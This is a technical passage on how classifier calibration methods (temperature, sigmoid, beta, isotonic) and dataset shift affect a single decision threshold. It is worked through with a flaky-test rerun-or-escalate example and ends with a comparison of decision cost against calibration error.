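If a calibrator g is strictly increasing, a case's calibrated probability reaches τ* exactly when its score reaches the raw cut-off s*, the one value that g maps to τ*. For the smooth maps, we can find s* by setting the log-odds of the calibrated probability equal to the log-odds of the threshold, λ = ln(τ*/(1 − τ*)), and solving for the score. In the table, σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) converts log-odds to a probability.

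| Calibrator | Parameters | Raw cut-off s* |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid on the score | a, c | (λ − c)/a |
| Sigmoid on the log-odds | a, c | σ((λ − c)/a) |
| Temperature | T | σ(T × λ) |
| Beta | a, b, c | the s that solves a × ln s − b × ln(1 − s) + c = λ |

The beta equation has no general closed-form solution when a and b differ. Its left side increases with s, however, so a computer can solve it by bisection. For example, with a threshold of 0.128, a = 0.8, b = 1.2 and c = −1.9, the cut-off is 0.425.

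At a single threshold, the calibrator affects decisions only through s*. Two calibrators that map the same score to τ* always lead to the same action, even if one of them is badly wrong at high scores. In *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025) prove that calibrating correctly and then applying τ* is the best rule available to someone who sees only the score. They also prove that moving the cut-off on the uncalibrated score does equally well when the true risk never falls as the score rises. Moving the cut-off does not save labels, though, because the operator still has to learn which score corresponds to τ*. Miscalibration adds no expected loss where the rule still takes the right action, however inaccurate the probability. Where the action is wrong, the expected loss per case is again (c_fp + c_fn) times the distance between the true risk and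 τ*.

An operator who keeps both the calibrator and the global threshold τ* from one month to the next therefore applies the same cut-off to the raw scores every month. The decisions stay right only if cases just above that cut-off still have a risk above τ* and cases just below it still have a risk below τ*.

### A scorer trained on balanced classes

When positives are rare, developers often train on equal numbers of positives and negatives. In the benchmark of Zhu and colleagues, 12.55 percent of the failed runs are flaky. Suppose a team trains a classifier on a balanced sample of these runs, and its scores are perfectly calibrated on balanced data. The team then uses the classifier on all failed runs. The earlier costs of 0.15 for the overhead, 1 for a false positive and 8 for a false negative give a threshold of 0.128.

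If the balancing was random, the move from balanced data to all failed runs is a pure label shift, so by Bayes' rule

true odds = s/(1 − s) × 0.1255/0.8745 = s/(1 − s) × 0.1436

A score of 0.5 therefore corresponds to a risk of 12.55 percent, the base rate. The threshold of 0.128 is slightly higher, so the right cut-off for the raw score is slightly above 0.5. Dividing the odds of the threshold, 0.1465, by the odds of the base rate, 0.1436, gives odds of 1.020, or a score of 0.505. If the team compares the raw score with 0.128 instead, the odds at the cut-off are 0.1465 × 0.1436 = 0.021, and it will rerun failures whose chance of being flaky is as low as about 2 percent.

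To see the harm this does, suppose the classifier gives four scores that are equally common in the balanced data. With the natural mix, 10,000 failed runs would fall into these groups.

| Raw score | Runs | Flaky | True risk | Action with 0.128 on the raw score | Right action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3,998 | 63 | 0.016 | escalate | escalate |
| 0.30 | 3,249 | 188 | 0.058 | rerun | escalate |
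| 0.70 | 1,751 | 439 | 0.251 | rerun | rerun |
| 0.90 | 1,002 | 565 | 0.564 | rerun | rerun |

The right actions cost 4,170 in total. Applying the 0.128 threshold to the raw score costs 6,214, because the team reruns 3,249 failures, only 188 of which are flaky. Escalating every failure would cost 10,040.

A sigmoid on the log-odds fully corrects the problem. Taking logarithms of the equation above turns the factor of 0.1436 into an added constant, so the right map has a slope of 1 and an intercept of ln 0.1436 = −1.94. The log-odds of the threshold are −1.92, so the cut-off is σ(−1.92 + 1.94) = 0.505. Beta calibration can represent the same map with a = b = 1.

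Temperature scaling cannot represent it. The formula has no intercept, so a score of 0.5 maps to a probability of 0.5 at every temperature, and a threshold below 0.5 always gives a raw cut-off below 0.5. The cut-off is 0.021 at a temperature of 2, 0.128 at 1, 0.277 at 0.5 and 0.452 at 0.1, and no temperature raises it to 0.505. A temperature of 0.1 would produce the right actions for these four scores, but only by assigning a probability of almost 1 to runs whose true risk is 0.564, which greatly increases the log loss.

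In this example, the best-fitting temperature is exactly 1, so temperature scaling leaves the scores unchanged. If we predict the class that the raw score makes more likely, we are correct for 90 percent of the runs that score 0.10 or 0.90 and 70 percent of those that score 0.30 or 0.70, just as in the balanced data, because the errors on the few positives and the many negatives balance out. An ECE based on the most likely class would be zero, while the ECE for the probability of flakiness is 0.225. A team that looked only at the first ECE would conclude that its model was perfectly calibrated, and would still spend 50 percent more than it needs to.

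Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only method in a broad family of linear corrections that never changes the predicted class. Users usually count this as an advantage because accuracy cannot fall, but here the predicted class should change, since a run that scores 0.70 is now three times as likely to be persistent as flaky. According to the documentation of the Python library scikit-learn, an intercept helps to move the decision boundary when a classifier favours the majority class.

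The intercept helps only if the calibration set has the natural share of positives. If the team balances the calibration set like the training set, the fit will return a slope of about 1 and an intercept of about 0, and the threshold will stay at 0.128. The team can then adjust the threshold instead, because the balanced probabilities are off by a known factor. Silva Filho and colleagues give the formula for when both kinds of error are equally bad. If r is the ratio of positives to negatives in training and r′ is the ratio in use, the new threshold is r/(r + r′). For the failed runs, this is 1/(1 + 0.1436) = 0.874. Because missing a flaky failure is much worse than the opposite error, the threshold then drops to 0.505, the same figure as before. Using both the intercept and the new threshold would correct for the base rate twice.

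### Flat steps near the threshold

Isotonic regression can assign the same probability to a range of raw scores, so the raw cut-off is the lowest score whose probability reaches τ*, and it can fall only at the edge of a step. The pooled step from 0.45 to 0.55 had a probability of 0.12, so with a threshold of 0.128 the team would escalate every run in that range, and its cut-off would lie above 0.55. If one more of the step's 100 calibration cases had been flaky, the probability would have been 0.13, and the team would rerun all the runs in that range instead.

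In the balanced-scorer example, the true risk is 0.105 at a score of 0.45 and 0.149 at 0.55. The threshold of 0.128 lies between these risks, so the right policy divides the range near the middle. A flat step cannot do this because it assigns the same probability to every score in the range. The loss per run is modest because both risks are close to the threshold. For a run with a risk of 0.149, the expected loss from escalating is 9 × (0.149 − 0.128), or about 0.19, higher than from rerunning. These losses add up when a large share of the traffic falls on one step. Software that records only the probabilities will then show thousands of runs tied at 0.12.

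Steps also change how the system responds to new costs. As the threshold moves from 0.121 to 0.129, a smooth calibrator shifts the cut-off gradually. With isotonic regression, no action changes until the threshold crosses the value of a step, and then the action changes for every case on that step. According to Kull and colleagues, scikit-learn draws straight lines between the fitted points, so the map rises gradually from one step to the next, but the steps remain flat.

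### Choosing by sample size

A smooth calibrator uses every label to fit two or three numbers, so it needs few labels but fits poorly if the true curve has a different shape. Isotonic regression can follow any rising curve, but it must learn each part of the curve from the labels nearby.

Kull and colleagues compared the methods on 41 public datasets, more than half of which have fewer than 1,000 cases, using seven kinds of classifier. On log loss, no method was significantly better than beta calibration for any classifier. For one boosting method, beta calibration had an average rank of 1.27 among four options, against 2.41 for the sigmoid, 3.12 for isotonic regression and 3.20 for no calibration. The log loss on 208 sonar recordings was 0.404 after beta calibration and 0.486 after isotonic regression, but on 35,000 images of letters it was 0.035 after either method. Isotonic regression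 generally ranked better on larger datasets, although its rank was almost unrelated to dataset size for boosted trees and random forests.

These results probably overstate the weakness of isotonic regression for an operator with one threshold. Log loss very heavily penalizes giving a positive case a probability of 0, but at a threshold of 0.128, probabilities of 0 and 0.01 lead to the same decision. On the Brier score, which penalizes such errors less, isotonic regression and beta calibration performed about equally well. Neither measure shows which method places the cut-off better, because that comparison needs the decision costs.

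The scikit-learn documentation advises against isotonic regression when the calibration set has far fewer than 1,000 cases. The total is only a rough guide. If positives are rare, a set of 10,000 cases may contain only 100 with a risk near the threshold, and the cut-off from a flexible calibrator will depend on those 100. The next table gives the standard error of an observed share of 0.128 and the range of raw cut-offs that errors of that size would produce in the balanced-scorer example.

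| Labelled cases near τ* | Standard error of the share | Range of raw cut-offs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.033 | 0.43 to 0.58 |
| 400 | 0.017 | 0.47 to 0.54 |
| 1,600 | 0.008 | 0.49 to 0.52 |

With 100 cases near the threshold, beta calibration or a sigmoid on the log-odds is the safer choice, since cases elsewhere on the scale help to determine the curve. With more than a thousand, isotonic regression can place the cut-off fairly well and does not require the right formula for the curve. Cases far from the threshold do not improve the isotonic fit near it. They can make a smooth calibrator of the wrong shape less accurate near τ*, because the fit may favour a large group of cases close to zero.

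When the choice is unclear, the operator can fit one calibrator of each kind and compare the two raw cut-offs. If few cases fall between them, the choice hardly affects the decisions. If many do, the operator can look at the share of positives among the labelled cases in that range. A share well above τ* favours the lower cut-off, and one well below τ* favours the higher. If the share is too uncertain to tell, the operator should label more cases in that range before trying a third method.

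### Separate data for training, calibration and testing

A classifier usually separates the cases it was trained on better than new ones. High scores on the training cases are almost always right, so a calibrator fitted to those cases would return probabilities that are too extreme for new ones. Scikit-learn's guide *Probability calibration* therefore tells users to calibrate on data not used to fit the model, and warns that they must check this themselves if the classifier has already been fitted. The test set must be separate from both the training data and the calibration data.

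*Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* (2026) fits a beta calibrator to predictions on the training part of each split, then uses it to correct predictions on the held-out part. Testing on held-out patients is fair, but it does not ensure that the calibration data are sound. If the classifier was trained on the same patients used for calibration, its scores for them may be overconfident, and the calibrator cannot detect this.

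Setting aside a calibration set leaves fewer labels for training, which is a problem when labels are scarce. To avoid this, Platt divided the data into three parts, trained a classifier on two of them and fit a calibrator on the third, and repeated this with each part in turn. Each new case goes through all three pairs of classifier and calibrator, and the final probability is the average of the three results. Every label is used for both training and calibration, but never for both with the same classifier. Each case has three raw scores, so the system no longer has a single raw cut-off. An operator who wants a cut-off to inspect and monitor should keep one classifier and one separate calibration set.

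If a team fits five calibrators and keeps the one with the lowest cost on the test set, that cost will tend to understate the calibrator's true cost. The team should choose the calibrator using only the calibration data, then use the test set once, at the end.

The labels in these sets also determine which event the probability refers to. Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, studied tasks on which human annotators disagree. A majority vote turns a 60–40 split into a "yes", so a calibrator fitted to majority votes gives overconfident estimates of how people's answers divide. In all nine combinations of model and dataset, the best temperature for the full set of answers was 1.26 to 3.48 times the one fitted to majority votes. Isotonic regression had the same problem. An operator should check that the costs used to set τ* refer to the same event as the labels, whether that is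 a majority vote, one expert's opinion or a test that passed on its second run.

For a system that will run for months, the training, calibration and test sets should follow one another in time. A team with a year of failed runs could train on the first eight months, calibrate on the next two and test on the last two. If it divided the runs at random, failures from a single storage outage would end up in all three sets, and the calibrator would be tested on an outage that had been used to fit it. By default, scikit-learn divides the data into five parts with similar shares of positives, without regard to dates, so some of its classifiers are trained on later cases than the ones used to calibrate them. Users have to supply a time-ordered split themselves.

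When the data are split by time, the classifier does not learn from the newest data, and the calibration set covers a short period that may be unusual. After testing, a team can reduce the first problem by refitting the calibrator on the latest four months, but the test result then applies to the earlier version. The new calibrator may have a different raw cut-off, so the team should compare the two calibrators before using the new one.

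## Working out which shifts leave the threshold valid

Whether the raw cut-off s* is still right in a new month or at a new site depends on r(s), the fraction of cases with score s that turn out positive in the new data.

### The condition at the cut-off

With r(s) in place of p, the earlier formula gives the expected saving from acting on a target case with score s: (c_fp + c_fn) × (r(s) − τ*). The old decisions therefore remain the best ones available from the score exactly when

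r(s) ≥ τ* for every s ≥ s*, and r(s) ≤ τ* for every s < s*

Scores that never occur in the target don't count, and where r(s) equals τ* both actions cost the same.

If the old probabilities are still calibrated in the target, the condition holds, because a rising calibrator reaches τ* exactly at s*. The condition can also hold when they are not calibrated. The next table shows two invented targets for the first batch of failed runs, with the threshold of 0.25 and the same number of runs at each score as before.

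| Old calibrated probability | Runs | Share flaky in target A | Share flaky in target B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 500 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| 0.10 | 250 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| 0.30 | 150 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| 0.70 | 100 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

The old probabilities are badly wrong in target A, with an ECE of 0.136, yet every run still gets the right action. In target B, three of the four probabilities are exactly right and the ECE is only 0.015, but the team reruns 150 failures it should escalate.

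Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, state the condition for averages. The share of positives must be higher than the threshold among cases scored above it, and lower than the threshold among cases scored below it. This is too lenient, because the condition has to hold at each score. In target B, 40 percent of the runs above the threshold are flaky, as are about 5 percent of those below it, so both averages meet the condition, but the 150 runs still get the wrong action.

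It also concerns only the best rule based on the score alone. If r(s) were 0.24 at every score below the cut-off and 0.26 at every score above it, the old cut-off would still be right, but the scores would rank cases so poorly that using it would reduce losses very little. And if r(s) rose above τ*, fell below it and rose above it again, no single cut-off would be right.

A bound on the cost of the old cut-off answers a different question. Debeaupuis (2025), in *Hierarchical biomarker thresholding*, studies medical scores that one hospital develops and another uses. Apart from an allowance for sampling error, the cost per patient at the new hospital is at most the cost at the old one plus

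(c_fp + c_fn) × |change in prevalence| + c_fn × π × D₁ + c_fp × (1 − π) × D₀

Here π is the old prevalence, D₁ is the change in the share of positives that score below the cut-off, and D₀ is the same change for negatives. Changes that move no cases across the cut-off add nothing to D₁ or D₀, so the bound can be small even when two hospitals' scores differ greatly overall. But the cut-off may no longer be the best one, and Debeaupuis does not claim that it is. After the storage fix in the first example, the old rule cost 0.18 per run, far below the bound of 0.70, but escalating everything would have cost less.

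### Label shift multiplies the odds

Under label shift we can calculate r(s) exactly. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a case with score s is positive, where π is the share of positives:

P(+ | s) / P(− | s) = [P(s | +) / P(s | −)] × [π / (1 − π)]

Label shift leaves the first bracket unchanged, because cases within each class still get the same scores. Only the second bracket changes. Dividing the target's odds by the source's odds gives

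new odds = old odds × k, with k = [π_target / (1 − π_target)] / [π_source / (1 − π_source)]

In *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers*, Tasche (2025) takes the formula from a 2002 paper by Saerens and colleagues and notes that statisticians knew a special case for logistic regression by 1979. The last section used the same correction to turn balanced scores into natural probabilities.

If the share of flaky failures falls from 12.55 to 5 percent, then k = 0.0526/0.1435 = 0.367. The threshold of 0.128 corresponds to odds of 0.1465, so a run with an old probability of 0.128 now has odds of 0.1465 × 0.367 = 0.054, or a probability of about 0.051. The old probability that now corresponds to 0.128 has odds of 0.1465/0.367 = 0.399, so it is about 0.285.

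| Old calibrated probability | Probability after the fall to 5% | Old action | Right action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.019 | escalate | escalate |
| 0.128 | 0.051 | rerun | escalate |
| 0.20 | 0.084 | rerun | escalate |
| 0.285 | 0.128 | rerun | either |
| 0.50 | 0.268 | rerun | rerun |
| 0.80 | 0.595 | rerun | rerun |

Every run with an old probability between 0.128 and 0.285 now gets the wrong action. The team can either correct the probabilities or move the cut-off on the old scale to 0.285, but again not both. If the flaky share had risen to 25 percent instead, the cut-off on the old scale would have dropped to 0.059.

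Tasche proves that label shift leaves the AUC unchanged, as the label shift after the storage fix did. A drop in AUC is therefore evidence of something other than label shift.

A cut-off can tolerate more label shift when fewer cases score near it. If scores vary smoothly, any change in the base rate puts some cases on the wrong side. If there are only a few distinct scores, the base rate can change somewhat before any decision becomes wrong. The balanced scorer from the last section gives four scores, and the cut-off lies between 0.30 and 0.70. Its decisions stay right as long as the flaky share is between 5.9 and 25.5 percent. At 5 percent, runs that score 0.70 have a risk of 0.109, and the team should stop rerunning them.

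Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, measured how changes in class frequencies affect neural networks for 30 medical image tasks. They sampled the held-out images so that the ratio between the most and least common class rose from 1 to 10. Calibration error generally grew with the ratio. Temperature scaling did not prevent this, as expected for a method without an intercept, and cut-offs tuned on the development data did not work well on the resampled images either. Adding an intercept for each class, fitted with weights for the new class frequencies, kept the error close to zero at every ratio. The sampling did not alter the images within each class, so the experiment confirms the arithmetic of label shift but is not evidence that real hospitals differ in this way. The arithmetic is easy to neglect. Of 53 papers that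 used the same datasets, Godau and colleagues found only one that explicitly mentioned recalibration.

The formula requires an estimate of the new class frequency and assumes label shift. Label shift is most plausible when the class causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms, and only the frequency of the class varies. For the failed runs, this means the remaining flaky failures must get the same mix of scores as the old ones did. A repair that removes one kind of flaky failure could easily break this assumption.

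### Covariate shift and cases that share a score

Covariate shift changes the mix of inputs but not P(y | x), so if a model outputs the true P(y | x) for each input, its probabilities stay correct and its threshold remains valid. Tasche calls this kind of shift "rather benign in principle" because the classifier needs no change.

A post-hoc calibrator gives a weaker guarantee. Its probabilities are right on average over all the inputs that share a score:

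r(s) = average of P(+ | x) over the inputs x with score s

This average depends on the mix of inputs that get the score s, and covariate shift can change that mix. Suppose that failed runs from two workloads, analytics and payments, all receive a probability of 0.20, but 5 percent of the analytics failures and 35 percent of the payments failures are flaky. If the two workloads are equally common at this score, the overall flaky share is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.20, so the probability is calibrated, and the team reruns all of these failures.

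Now the analytics workload grows until it supplies 90 percent of these runs. The share becomes 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.08, well below the threshold of 0.128, so the team should escalate all of them if it has only the score to go on. Neither workload has become more or less flaky. The old action was right until analytics made up about 74 percent of the runs at this score. The team can't detect the change from the scores, since all these runs still get 0.20, but it could by counting runs by workload.

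With separate probabilities of 0.05 and 0.35, the team would have escalated the analytics failures and rerun the payments failures in both periods, whatever the mix. Refitting the calibrator on the new data cannot separate the two workloads, because any function of the old probability gives both the same number. Tasche shows that such a function can recover the true probability of every input in the target only if the old probability already contains all the information in the input about the class there, an assumption that looks natural but "actually is rather strong".

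van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, connects the kinds of shift to the causal direction of a prediction. A prognosis predicts an effect from its causes, for example a future heart attack from age and cholesterol. A diagnosis predicts a cause from its effects, for example a disease from symptoms. Suppose hospitals differ only in how common the causes are. The prognosis then faces covariate shift and the diagnosis faces label shift. The paper concludes that prognostic models keep their calibration but not their AUC, and that diagnostic models keep their AUC but not their calibration. If the hospital also influences the effect directly, neither has to survive.

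The result for diagnosis agrees with the odds formula. The result for prognosis holds if the model's probability is right for each input, but it does not always hold if the model is only calibrated in the usual sense. The two workloads are a counterexample, because the probability of 0.20 was calibrated in one mix and not in the other. The paper's simulation cannot distinguish these two cases because its models use a single input, so each score corresponds to one input value. The paper's test on published heart disease models does not settle the question either, because it compares AUCs and only 16 of its 1,170 validation studies concern diagnostic models.

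A flaky-failure classifier probably falls between the two cases, because the workload and software version come before the failure and the error messages come after it. Van Amsterdam suggests that a developer who wants predictable behaviour can try to use only causes or only effects as inputs, but this may discard useful information.

### Concept shift and the limits of unlabelled data

When Zhu and colleagues apply their threshold to another version of the database, the new version may change why tests fail as well as which tests fail, so the same error message could mean something different. This is concept shift. As in the example of the cats relabelled as dogs, unlabelled data cannot reveal it, because the same inputs are compatible with any new relationship between inputs and classes, including some that put r(s) above τ* and others that put it below.

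The same gap appears in general learning theory. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, proves a bound on the share of target cases that a model misclassifies:

target error ≤ λ + discrepancy + ε

The discrepancy is the largest increase, from source inputs to target inputs, in how often the model disagrees with any one rule in a reference class of simple rules. The operator can estimate it without labels. The term ε is a small error left over from training. The remaining term, λ, is the lowest sum of source error and target error for any one rule in the reference class. Earlier bounds also included the model's own source error. Stavropoulos removes that term by changing the training objective, but λ is unavoidable in the worst case, and in general nobody can estimate it without target labels. If every label flipped, each rule's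 two errors would add up to 1, so λ would be 1 and the bound would be useless.

Knowing the new share of positives isn't enough to tell whether the threshold is still valid either. Banks are often in this position, as Tasche explains, because they can estimate how many current borrowers will default but not yet which ones. Suppose a team has the balanced scorer's scores for 9,205 new failed runs and knows that 460 of them, or 5 percent, are flaky failures. The next table shows two ways those 460 could be distributed.

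| Raw score | Runs | Flaky under label shift | Share | Flaky in another possible target | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3,958 | 23 | 0.006 | 3 | 0.001 |
| 0.30 | 3,130 | 69 | 0.022 | 47 | 0.015 |
| 0.70 | 1,473 | 161 | 0.109 | 200 | 0.136 |
| 0.90 | 644 | 207 | 0.321 | 210 | 0.326 |

The team would see the same scores and the same total in both cases. But with a threshold of 0.128, it should escalate the 1,473 runs that score 0.70 if the first case holds, and rerun them if the second does. The second case could happen if a repair mostly removed flaky failures that looked persistent.

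Choosing a correction therefore also means choosing an assumption about the shift. Tasche describes a credit-risk method called scaling, which multiplies every old probability by the same factor until the average matches the new share. For runs that score 0.90, scaling gives a probability of 0.266 and the label-shift formula gives 0.321. Both sets of probabilities average 5 percent, and the unlabelled data give no reason to prefer either.

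The team can label a modest number of runs instead of relying on the assumption. If it labelled 600 randomly chosen runs with a score of 0.70, the difference between shares of 0.109 and 0.136 would be about two standard errors.

### Calibration within many groups

The two workloads caused trouble because the probability was calibrated for the pooled runs but not for each workload. Multicalibration, an idea from research on fairness, requires calibration within many overlapping groups. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift*, write the condition as

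E[(Y − f(X)) × h(X) | f(X)] = 0 for every h in a set H

Y is 1 for a positive and 0 for a negative, f(X) is the predicted probability, and h(X) is a weight. If h is 1 for members of a group and 0 otherwise, the condition requires calibration within that group. A model multicalibrated for the two workloads cannot give both workloads a probability of 0.20.

The weights can also describe a covariate shift. The density ratio w(x) is how common an input x is in the target divided by how common it is in the source. When analytics grows from 50 to 90 percent of the runs at one score, w is 1.8 for analytics and 0.2 for payments. Under covariate shift, an average over the target equals an average over the source with weights w. So if w belongs to H, the condition with h = w means that the average gap between outcome and prediction is zero at every predicted probability in the target too. The model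 is then calibrated on the target, and the threshold is valid. For the pooled probability of 0.20, the weighted gap is 0.9 × (0.05 − 0.20) + 0.1 × (0.35 − 0.20) = −0.12, which equals the fall from 0.20 to 0.08.

With this approach, the developer needs no data from the target, only a set H rich enough to include the shifts that may occur. *Universal adaptability*, by Kim, Kern and colleagues, applies the approach to estimating a population average, such as a death rate, from a survey of a different population. The usual method reweights the survey for each new population. The paper proves that, for any target with the same P(y | x) as the survey, one model trained once on the survey has an error at most slightly larger than that of reweighting.

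That theorem uses a weaker property called multiaccuracy, which drops the condition on f(X) and requires only that the weighted errors average to zero over all cases. Using a threshold requires the full version, in which they average to zero at each predicted probability. Suppose half the runs get a probability of 0.10 and half get 0.20, while the true rate is 0.15 everywhere. The average prediction is right, but the team escalates half the runs when it should rerun them all.

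Kim and colleagues trained a random forest on one US health survey to predict 15-year mortality, then used it to estimate the mortality rate in another. The rates were 27.7 and 17.6 percent, so using the first survey's rate for the second would have given an error of 10.1 percentage points. The plain random forest was off by 1.1 points, and the version corrected for multiaccuracy was off by 0.5. Among people aged 18 to 24, the correction cut the error from 6.0 to 1.8 points, but among those aged 75 and over, it raised the error from 0.5 to 2.2.

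In their second experiment, on voting, they created artificial shifts of increasing strength. A model corrected with decision trees did well when a decision tree had generated the shift, but made considerable errors when a logistic formula had generated it. The set H therefore has to fit the shift, and *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) expresses any shortfall as the distance between the true density ratio and the nearest weight function in H. A developer can make H larger, but more groups require more labels. Even then, no weighting of the source data can represent inputs that never occurred in it.

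To go beyond covariate shift, Wu and colleagues let the weights depend on the class as well as the input. If a model satisfies their condition for every weight in H, and H contains the joint density ratio of every possible target, then no recalibration of the predicted probability can reduce the squared error in any target. An operator with a fixed calibrator would like such a model, but it may not exist. The true P(y | x) always satisfies the condition when the weights depend only on inputs, but if H includes the weight h = y, only a model that predicts every outcome perfectly does.

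Label shift is this hard case, because its density ratio depends only on the class. By the odds formula, a model stays calibrated when the base rate changes only if all its probabilities are 0 or 1. Unless the classes are perfectly separable, a team cannot train such a model and has to correct the odds instead.

### Calibration in several training domains

A developer with labelled data from several sites can check calibration at each one. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a classifier that assigns some patients a 0.9 probability of illness. If 85 percent of those patients are ill at one hospital and 95 percent at another, the classifier may be relying on a feature whose relationship to illness differs between hospitals, such as the marks that technicians put on X-rays.

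If a model is calibrated at every training site, it is also calibrated on any mixture of those sites, because at each predicted probability, the outcome occurs with that frequency in every part of the mixture. This holds for any type of model or data. It applies when an operator's traffic moves between known workloads, but not when the operator adds a new one.

For new sites, Wald and colleagues prove a stronger result under much stricter conditions. A feature is "spurious" if its relation to the class varies from site to site. The result assumes that the classifier is linear, that the features follow normal distributions within each class, that the training sites differ enough from one another, and that there are more than twice as many training sites as spurious features. Under these conditions, a classifier that is calibrated at every training site must ignore the spurious features, so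 it is also calibrated at every new site of the same kind. Ten spurious features would require at least 21 training sites.

The proof also assumes that the site has no direct effect on the class. In the classification version, the share of positives is the same at every site, so the theorem does not cover the label shift that moved the cut-off from 0.128 to 0.285. Wald and colleagues add that the results hold for unlimited data, and they regard the theory as motivation for their methods rather than a full justification.

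They tested three of these methods on new domains. The simplest fits one isotonic calibrator to the pooled data. The second fits the isotonic calibrator that minimises the squared error on the worst training domain. The third, CLOvE, fine-tunes the classifier itself with a penalty for miscalibration in each domain. These are the results for a standard classifier.

| Task | Measure | Original | Pooled isotonic | Worst-domain isotonic | CLOvE |
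|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour tissue | Accuracy at a new hospital | 66.7% | 71.2% | 71.2% | 75.8% |
| Land use in satellite images | Accuracy in the worst new region | 32.6% | 33.1% | 37.2% | 44.2% |
| Toxic comments | Average accuracy across groups | 63.7% | 77.0% | 79.0% | 80.4% |

The gains are large, but the table measures accuracy, not whether a probability of 0.128 still meant 0.128 at the new hospital. Isotonic calibration is also limited, because no single calibrator can be right at two hospitals if the same score means 85 percent at one and 95 percent at the other. This is why CLOvE changes the classifier. That disagreement doesn't affect decisions at a threshold of 0.128, however, because both frequencies are far above it. An operator with several labelled sites can therefore check whether, at every site, cases just above s* are positive at least as often as τ* and cases just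 below it at most as often. This is easier than checking whether the model is calibrated at each site.

Multi-distribution learning, which minimizes a model's highest loss across sites, does not produce calibration at every site. Verma and colleagues show that the best such model gives the true probabilities for the site where outcomes are hardest to predict. At any other site, its calibration error is at most the difference between that site's lowest achievable loss and the hardest site's. They also prove that perfect calibration at the other sites requires special assumptions about how the sites are related. At the easier sites, the better the model separates the cases, the more calibration error the worst-case guarantee permits.

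A guarantee about the training loss also doesn't automatically cover the operator's costs. Verma and colleagues prove that decisions based on the model are optimal in the worst case only if the decision costs are consistent with the loss used in training. Suppose the inputs reveal nothing about flakiness at two sites, where 12.55 and 5 percent of runs are flaky. A model trained to minimise the worse of the two sites' log losses predicts 0.1255 for every run at both. With a threshold of 0.128, both teams escalate everything, which is right at both sites even though the predicted probability is more than twice the true rate at the second. With a threshold of 0.10, both teams rerun everything, which is wrong for every run at the second site.

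## Testing by decision cost as well as calibration error

As the example of the two sites showed, the same calibration error can be harmless at one threshold and lead to the wrong action at another. A test of a threshold reused on new data therefore has to measure decision cost as well as calibration error.

### The excess cost of a threshold rule

As shown earlier, acting on a target case with score s rather than leaving it alone saves an expected (c_fp + c_fn) × (r(s) − τ*), where r(s) is the share of positives at that score. A rule that takes the wrong action there loses the size of this amount, and a rule that takes the right action loses nothing. Averaged over all cases,

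excess cost per case = (c_fp + c_fn) × average of d(s)

where d(s) is |r(s) − τ*| if the rule takes the wrong action at score s, and 0 if it takes the right one. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove this formula for general utilities.

Two invented models of the same 1,000 failed runs, 160 of them flaky, show how far the excess cost can depart from the ECE. The costs are again 1 for a false positive, 8 for a missed flaky failure and 0.15 for rerun overhead, so the threshold is 0.128.

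| Model | Predicted probability | Runs | Share flaky | Action | Right action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.01 | 700 | 0.10 | escalate | escalate |
| Model 1 | 0.90 | 300 | 0.30 | rerun | rerun |
| Model 2 | 0.12 | 900 | 0.14 | escalate | rerun |
| Model 2 | 0.34 | 100 | 0.34 | rerun | rerun |

Model 1 has an ECE of 0.243, but all its actions are right, and its total cost is 815. Model 2 has an ECE of only 0.018, but it takes the wrong action on 900 of the 1,000 runs. Its excess cost is 9 × 0.9 × (0.14 − 0.1278) ≈ 0.099 per run, and its total cost is 1,089. Rerunning everything would cost 990, so the team would do better without Model 2.

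The ECE sets an upper bound on the excess cost. If the prediction and the true frequency lie on opposite sides of τ*, the frequency is at least as close to τ* as it is to the prediction. Jakaite and Schetinin (2026) use this step in *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* to show that the excess cost is at most (c_fp + c_fn) times the average error of the probabilities. With costs of 1 and 8 and an ECE of 0.02, the excess cost can be up to 0.18 per run. It comes close to the bound when most predictions lie very near the threshold.

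The ceiling applies to the exact ECE, not to the binned estimate that most papers publish. With ten bins of equal width, a threshold of 0.128 falls inside the bin from 0.1 to 0.2, so the estimate averages over cases on both sides of the threshold. Suppose 100 runs have a prediction of 0.11 and a true share of 0.17, while another 100 have a prediction of 0.17 and a true share of 0.11. The average prediction and the average true share are both 0.14, so the bin shows no error, but all 200 runs get the wrong action.

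No choice of costs would make the ECE rank models as decision cost does. Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* by changing a single prediction. Total decision cost is a sum over cases, even when it is a weighted average over different thresholds, so the effect of the change depends only on that case. The effect on the ECE also depends on the other predictions in the bin. Raising one prediction lowers the ECE if the bin's predictions are too low on average, and raises it if they are too high.

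The Brier score and the log loss are both weighted averages of decision cost across thresholds, but their weights rarely match an operator's costs. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The log loss gives a threshold t the weight 1/(t(1 − t)), which grows without limit as t approaches 0 or 1, where one kind of error has almost no cost and always making the same decision is nearly optimal. Accuracy puts all its weight on 0.5. Schneider and colleagues propose choosing the weights to suit the application. For an operator with one threshold, all the weight belongs on τ*, and the measure becomes the decision cost at that threshold.

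In practice, the ECE is also a poor guide to how much recalibration will reduce decision cost. Perez-Lebel and colleagues applied six pre-trained language models to 14 hate-speech datasets, with 11 thresholds from 0.01 to 0.99. Their estimate of the excess cost, based on the observed frequencies in 15 bins, had a squared correlation of 0.88 with the actual gain from isotonic regression. The ECE and three other measures of calibration error had very little correlation with the gain from any of five recalibration methods.

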